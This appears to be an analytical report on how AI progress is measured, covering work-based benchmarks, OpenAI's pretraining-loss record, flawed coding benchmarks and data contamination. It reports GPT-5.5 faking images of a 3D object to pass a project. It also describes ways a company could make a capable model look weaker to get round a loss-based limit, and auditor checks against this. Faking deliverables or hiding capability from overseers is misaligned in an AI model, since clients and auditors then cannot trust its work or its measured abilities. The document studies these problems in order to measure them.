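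OpenAI's score is now about 12 times what it was with GPT-5. But about four-fifths of Astra's freelance projects failed the client test, even though Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems and nearly all of the games in ARC-AGI-3.

### Why the two tests give such different levels

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval in 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains much of this difference. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval's tasks as writing, web searches and administrative work that many professions share. These suit language models. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, sound and video work, where an agent must look at or listen to what it has made to find faults. It also leaves out back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge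 it on a web page. Including that work would probably have raised the scores.

The projects are also larger, averaging 28.9 hours of human work compared with seven for GDPval. A larger project has more parts, and one missing part can make the whole delivery unacceptable. In GDPval, by contrast, a flawed report can still win if the expert's version is worse.

Another difference is that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which work is the freelancer's, so any prejudice against AI could lower the scores. They also spend only about 11 minutes on each project, which could raise scores if they miss hidden mistakes. This hardly mattered when most failures were obvious, and the evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets harder to judge, so the recent scores are probably less certain than the early ones.

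An agent could match freelancers in general with a score considerably below 100%, because a second competent freelancer would sometimes do worse than the first and fail the project.

### How OpenAI's agents perform on its own research

OpenAI also measures how well its agents do the work of its own researchers. In 2026 it published two reports called *Research acceleration*, one in September and one in November. For the September report, an AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

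EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks that researchers wanted done, so they are less artificial than benchmark tasks. But the mix of tasks changed during the period. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of them, the success rate would rise even if the models didn't improve. If they began delegating harder tasks, the rate would understate the models' improvement. OpenAI cautions that its figures can't separate changes in ability from changes in what researchers delegate.

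The condition "without human help" matters because an agent that a researcher corrects once or twice is not the "highly autonomous" system that OpenAI's charter describes, though it can still save hours of work. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A program can test this code, but the code has to fit into a large private system and run efficiently, so familiarity with that system may matter more than how easily someone can check the result.

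Researchers were less impressed with the agents' judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

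### Why reinforcement learning favors checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and training can involve an enormous number of them. Suppose a model makes a million attempts. If the tasks have numerical answers, a program can check all the attempts almost at once for very little money. If each attempt is a business report that takes an expert an hour to grade, as in GDPval, the grading would take one person about 500 years of full-time work.

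An AI judge would be much cheaper, and on GDPval the results are encouraging. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges did badly. According to Xinzhiyuan, the Center for AI Safety adjusted its judges to match human ratings of older models, but the adjusted judges then gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its real score and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its real score.

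A judge's mistakes are a particular problem in training. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of an object, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the object's shape. If an automatic judge accepted such images, training would teach GPT-5.5 to fake more of them. A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to fool.

Some work also takes too long to produce a result. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimization, which aims to raise a website's position in search results, because an evaluator would have to wait to see if it worked. Developers can still train models on the parts of such jobs that a program can check, and habits such as testing one's own work may carry over to the other parts. How much they carry over is the main uncertainty about what progress in mathematics and programming implies for other work.

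### Whether checkable and open-ended work are drifting apart

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They question forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of research ability ask an agent to improve a fixed number, such as a model's training speed. A researcher also has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognize when an approach has failed.

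Their main evidence is a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped carry out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

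The agent did all the engineering without help but made little progress on either question. The authors gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Both times, the agent started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but it tested them on datasets that were too small or artificial and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It then spent less than half of its budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as human reviewers, but the agent mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

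Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the authors knew they were grading an AI system's work. The authors might also have preferred their own method. The agent's decisions were poor enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, and a single round of tests can establish a gap without showing that it is growing.

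The Remote Labor Index, which has results from more than one date, counts against the broadest version of the argument. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, even though a program can't reliably judge the projects. Whatever developers trained their models to do, much of the improvement extended to work that needs human evaluators.

Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the scale used to measure it. From July to the autumn, OpenAI's score on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 16.1% to 41.3%. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 67 to 56 percentage points, but this means little because FrontierMath was nearly saturated. Measured by the odds of success, the gap widened, because the odds rose about eightfold on FrontierMath and less than fourfold on the index.

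The index's tasks are also not very open-ended in Kapoor and colleagues' sense. The client has already decided what to make and described it in a brief, so the second agent can compare the work with it point by point. The chasm is therefore most convincing for work in which people must decide what the task is and when the answer is good enough. OpenAI's researchers made a similar complaint about their agents.

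Epoch AI's tests of its own office work fall somewhere between these cases. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the model has to gather some of the context itself. In February, AI systems failed every task that an Epoch AI researcher gave them from his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks. Because the two sets are different, the rise only suggests improvement. In November, the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

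Repeated tests of the same open-ended work would settle the question better, but they are rare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) finds that almost every published test of this kind lacks a clear definition of what it measures, a record of human help, public logs, or results that report cost and ability together. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models.

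### What work-based tests leave out

Neither benchmark covers manual work, although OpenAI's charter does not exclude it. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication between people. The Remote Labor Index omits teamwork and projects that require client contact, such as tutoring. An agent could score 100% on both and still be unable to manage a project, calm an angry customer or repair a sink.

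Responsibility is harder to test. On a benchmark, a clumsy logo and a faked 3D image each count as one failure, but a client who discovered the fake might never hire that freelancer again. Employers also need someone to decide whether the work is safe to use. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, and tested the repair, then left an engineer to decide whether to put it into use.

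In both tests, each task also stands alone, with no experience carried over from earlier ones. An employee gets better at a job by gradually learning, for example, which figures the manager distrusts and which supplier is always late. Todd listed learning from more than about a week of experience among the things AI systems did worse than almost all people. A test made of separate tasks cannot detect this weakness, however many occupations it covers.

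Adoption is a separate matter, since the charter's test is only whether AI systems can outperform people. It has been fast but uneven. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex. At other organizations, the share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

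Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because statistics on growth and employment may not reflect a new ability until long after it appears. Electricity and computers, for example, took years or decades to spread through the economy. Better models will not remove every cause of this delay. In medicine, according to Kapoor and colleagues, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find quicker ways to test them.

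## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. Unlike benchmarks of paid work, it doesn't depend on which projects someone selects or who judges the results. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. Loss fell slowly for more than three years, then began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, did not speed up at the same time, so only the loss record suggests a breakthrough in 2026.

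### Why prediction might measure intelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post proposing that AI companies agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large dataset. He also describes this process as training a compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent.

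If a model assigns probability p to the next token, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Anyone with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly. The better a model predicts a file, the less space the file takes. By OpenAI's figures, storing 1,000 tokens of the company's code would take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and about 1,310 with GPT-4.

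To compress text well, a model has to exploit every regularity in it, not only easy ones like spelling and punctuation. To predict the next line of a program, it may need to know what a function 200 lines earlier does, or which fault the programmer is trying to fix. The score depends on many skills, so a developer can't raise it much by training for one kind of question. This measure is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, under which agents score higher if they find simple patterns in many environments.

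Averaging the loss over all tokens has strengths, but it can hide gains in understanding, because most tokens are poor evidence of understanding. Suppose predicting 1% of the tokens in a file requires knowing what the program is for, and a new model raises their probability from 10% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.016. A model could get the same reduction by becoming slightly better at guessing how programmers lay out their code.

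OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of the training data, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination. Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools, reports that OpenAI already preferred this test to public benchmarks when it trained GPT-4.5, because benchmark questions so often appear in training data.

### Thirteen models on the same code

The engineer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart is the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens. **Perplexity** is e raised to the loss, and it equals the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain.

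Two news summaries give some of the values. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) has those from Pachocki's text, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) has approximate ones for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5:

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
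| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots the losses by date and fits a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

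Raschka's explanation uses natural logarithms, so a fall in loss of 0.022 a year reduces perplexity by 2.2% a year (a factor of e^(−0.022)), and a fall of 0.156 reduces it by 14.4%. If OpenAI had used logarithms to base 2, the reductions would be 1.5% and 10.2%, and the ratio between the slopes would still be 7.1.

How the trend is fitted affects the estimated speedup more than the unit does. METR estimates a speedup of roughly four to ten times, depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

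A single slope also describes the years before 2026 poorly, because loss fell unevenly. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was much larger. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only returned to about the loss OpenAI had reached with GPT-4.5 more than a year earlier.

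It therefore makes sense to also measure the decline from GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. By the time of Pachocki's post, 21 months later, OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76. So loss fell by at least 0.066 a year, which is three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. Loss did start to fall faster, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on whether the plateau counts as the normal pace or as an interruption.

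### Why loss began to fall faster

Scaling laws would lead one to expect the opposite, because steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

More compute could still explain a temporary speedup. Under the 2020 law for compute, which has an exponent of 0.050, the slope before 2026 would require pretraining compute to grow by only about 60% a year, while the slope since then would require about 45-fold growth a year. Both figures are crude, because the exponent comes from different text and older training methods, and the formula ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove. But no company can add chips at anything close to a 45-fold annual rate, so compute alone could account for the change only if OpenAI had moved a great many chips from other work to pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help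 to settle the question, but OpenAI has not published those figures.

The rest could come from more efficient use of compute, and these gains may have built up while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, recalls OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's line. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and used spare computing capacity for a quick series of larger runs. gw estimates that Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so this schedule is possible.

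gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It explains the plateau as well as the fall, which the other explanations do not. It also implies that most of the fall is a one-off gain. Once OpenAI has used up the stored improvements and the spare capacity, loss should fall more slowly again.

If AI-assisted research explained the fall, the implication would be the opposite, since better models could keep speeding up the work. But it does not explain the start of the fall well. A model OpenAI released in early 2026 rests largely on research from 2025 or before, and as late as March 2026 OpenAI's agents usually could not finish a few hours of research work without help. AI-assisted research could explain more of the later improvement, since OpenAI's researchers credit Codex with some of the key insights behind the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki writes that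 an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he seems to think most of the effect is still ahead.

Other explanations concern the test more than the models. Developers now train models on far more code, partly to build coding agents. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that if OpenAI's newer training data contains more code of the kind it tests on, loss on that code could fall much faster than loss on ordinary text. Recent models would also look better than they are if the test code included code written by similar models.

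The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from open models, which anyone can download and test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether calculated the perplexity of base models (models after pretraining alone) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. He reports that the three results correlated strongly and that his conclusions hardly changed when he switched between them. Perplexity on code therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for perplexity in general, at least in these models. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code, which presumably has its own conventions. OpenAI could check whether the result holds for its models by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary text.

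Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 2% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and the average loss would be about 0.018 too high. That is most of a year's progress at the old pace, so loss may have fallen more during the plateau than the chart shows. The switch would not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

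Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the amount of test code is small. All the models predict the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample should affect their scores in similar ways. The bigger concern is that a small sample may represent only a few kinds of programming.

### What a given loss means

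Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more major changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years and reaching 0.68 more than three and a half. The expected dates therefore differ by years depending on whether gw's explanation is right or the speedup lasts.

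The link between loss and ability is much less certain than the arithmetic. Mowshowitz quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki identified a loss of 0.76 as important only after the mathematical results were known. He predicted "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but that phrase is too vague for a clear test.

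Earlier research gives the idea some support. Du and colleagues found that their own models got similar scores at equal loss, and confirmed the relationship in two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia. All these models predate large-scale reasoning training, which later weakened the relationship.

Nobody knows the lowest loss that a perfect predictor could reach on OpenAI's code, so nobody knows how much of the avoidable error the recent gain removed. If the minimum is 0.60, then going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 removed almost half of it. If the minimum is 0.20, the same fall removed only a fifth. Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the difficulties with his proposal, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

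### Why the capability index has no matching break

According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed pace when OpenAI's loss did. The best ECI score rose by 21 points in the year to November 2026, compared with an earlier trend of 14 points a year. That is about one and a half times as fast, far less than seven times.

Part of the explanation is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki with a comparison of several models. oaoage reports his figures, which use an index called AECI with scores close to those of the ECI:

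| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. Someone who followed only OpenAI's loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so lower loss helps a model without reasoning training.

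Ivanov made a more systematic estimate using 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's perplexity and its release date, which accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction, such as reinforcement learning or longer answers.

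In 2024 and 2025, close to 100% of OpenAI's progress came from sources other than lower pretraining loss. That share must have fallen in 2026 if lower loss improved the models as much as expected. But this additional source of progress should also have made the total rise faster, and it is unclear why it did not.

In a research note dated December 5, which Techkoll summarizes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a possible answer, that models also differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures one prediction at a time. But on most benchmarks a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its score also depends on whether it can follow a plan, notice a mistake and build on earlier steps. Both indexes let models use this extra output freely.

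Suppose a company's models gained 2 points on the index from better prediction and 12 from better use of output in 2025, then 10 and 4 in 2026. The first source of progress became five times as fast, but the total was 14 points in both years, so the index would show a straight line. The second source would have to slow down just as the first sped up, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were independent. It would be less strange if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, though METR's note is only a hypothesis and had less review than its full reports.

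Researchers could test the hypothesis by making OpenAI's models answer without writing out any reasoning. If METR is right, the models' scores under that condition should have begun to rise faster in early 2026. If those scores didn't accelerate either, the fall in loss probably reflects something that doesn't raise benchmark scores, such as familiarity with OpenAI's code.

The ECI may also have only begun to respond, since the best models of November scored well above its trend line. Developers also need time to build finished products on a new base model.

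### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it would be a poor basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic is not equivalent to 0.8 at OpenAI, and only the slopes can be compared.

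METR added Anthropic's figures to its analysis and found that the company's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may come partly from the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This supports gw's account, because a company without a long plateau would have fewer unused improvements to release. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain the apparent speedup at Anthropic. Some causes may be common across the industry, such as larger training runs or help from AI agents.

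Anthropic's ECI scores had begun rising faster somewhat earlier, in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist asks whether this speedup came simply from large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speedup to AI agents, because agents then were not good enough, so a doubling of pace does not by itself show that AI is speeding up research.

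Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, and Anthropic's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. He also objects that how a company trains a model or formats the test can change the measured loss. He adds that if companies agreed to a limit on loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He prefers to track several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

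Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies with a stake in which measure others adopt. Their positions are closer than their disagreement suggests, since Pachocki acknowledges that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare. The evidence supports using loss to follow one component of progress at one company, but not as a complete measure of intelligence.

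Neither record includes Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz urged Google to publish its losses too, even if they can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the trend across a company's own models matters most at first. Without those losses, this measure can't show whether pretraining at Google DeepMind also stalled and recovered.

### How a company could distort the number

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss but warn that a company could get around it. Their simplest example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because loss is calculated from the logarithm of the correct token's probability, a single Z in the text makes the model's average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since almost any job can be done without that letter.

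An auditor would notice this trick, but other changes are harder to judge. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, which could make them worse at ordinary prediction without making them less capable. It might adopt an unusual tokenizer or add training data that raises the loss. Some of these changes could have legitimate purposes, so what counts as cheating may be unclear. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train a suspect model further to see whether it has hidden abilities.

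These tricks all make a model look weaker, which would help a company only if it faced a limit, and OpenAI faced no such limit when it trained the models on its chart. A company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would instead train on text that closely resembles the test. Publishing the losses doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI chose the code, keeps it private and measures its own models. An independent group could reduce both risks by testing every company's base models on the same newly written text and measuring the loss per character instead of per token, so the choice of tokenizer would no longer matter.

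## How a score can rise without general ability rising

Contamination can raise a benchmark score even when nobody intends to cheat, because public questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. A wider issue is **construct validity**, whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test with secret questions can still lack construct validity if it accepts bad work or rewards a much narrower skill than its name suggests.

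### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug that the project has since fixed, along with the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. A program then runs tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test.

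Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements. The best models of early 2025 solved between 40% and 52% of the problems. The record reached 74.9% that August and had risen only to 80.9% by February 2026.

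*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates the slowdown. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In about another fifth, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covers a single fault, but its tests check the repair of three.

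The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best model was already within a few points of that.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions didn't contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced the correct fix and its line numbers.

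Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task never states, a model will usually fail unless it remembers the official fix. The last few points before 100% may therefore measure memory more than programming skill.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the test no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, and it stopped reporting its results. Its evidence shows that the models had already seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also had some incentive to drop the test because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, although OpenAI also published embarrassing examples from its own model.

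OpenAI instead recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, but estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken too.

The best model scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete repair. But reviewers gave this as the main problem in only 9.4% of all tasks, so the model probably also met some requirements that its instructions had left out. It could have followed the project's usual style, guessed well or remembered the original code. Broken tasks alone can't explain the whole rise from 23.3%, but they make the exact score a poor measure of the model's ability.

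### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what a software project needs from new code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project.

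The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

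After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automated tests. Across all the problems, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke other code or did not fix the bug.

This seems to be strong evidence that the benchmark exaggerated how much finished work these models could do, but much weaker evidence that it exaggerated the pace of progress. Approval rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

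The score also did not reflect some real progress. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automated tests cannot detect.

METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style, and newer models may do better even without such instructions. Still, the gap may help explain METR's finding in early 2025 that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified.

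### Fresh versions of old questions

Researchers can test for memorization by writing new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. If a model does much better on the old set, its training data probably included some of those questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. The team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. Reviewers shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder.

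Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, including several in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no gap. Models that assigned more probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had memorized some of it. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap could also appear if the two sets of problems were imperfectly matched, and a model's answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

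A model could memorize some questions and still be able to reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it. Mistral's largest model had no gap, although its smaller ones did. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. They suspect a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the answers.

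GSM-Symbolic, a better-known test, contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the names and numbers changed. All 25 models tested seemed to do worse on the new versions, and the paper came to the harsher conclusion that language models lack genuine reasoning ability.

That conclusion now looks too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that finds one problem hard will probably struggle with all 50 versions of it, so the 5,000 new questions are not independent pieces of evidence. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Some models did have real weaknesses, but these differed from model to model.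 The retest left out OpenAI's four models, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

Nobody seems to have published a GSM1k comparison for the leading models of late 2026, and it would probably reveal little. By mid-2024 the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves almost no room for a gap. More recent evidence comes from harder tests, and it is mixed:

- *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that most of six leading models did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. The average drop was 20 percentage points in law and in ethics. These subjects also belonged to the categories whose questions were easiest to find on the web. Rewording a legal question can change its meaning, however, so memorization may not account for the whole drop.
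- *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of questions from Korean exams and asked them to continue. The models rarely reproduced the rest, even with the exam's name and year as a hint. This is mildly reassuring, but the models often didn't try to continue the question, and a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

The small gaps in school arithmetic scores in 2024 have mostly disappeared because the test became too easy. In early 2026, leading models were still recalling material from harder public tests. It is unknown whether the newest models do this as much.

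### Practice on near copies

Testing a model on new questions in the same style can show whether it memorized answers, but not whether it learned a skill that is useful only for that style of question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, using Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched that data for near copies, which pose essentially the same task as a test question in different words.

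The team found at least one near copy of every problem in the programming test MBPP and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Companies usually filter out contamination by searching for matching text, but no standard method the team tried removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

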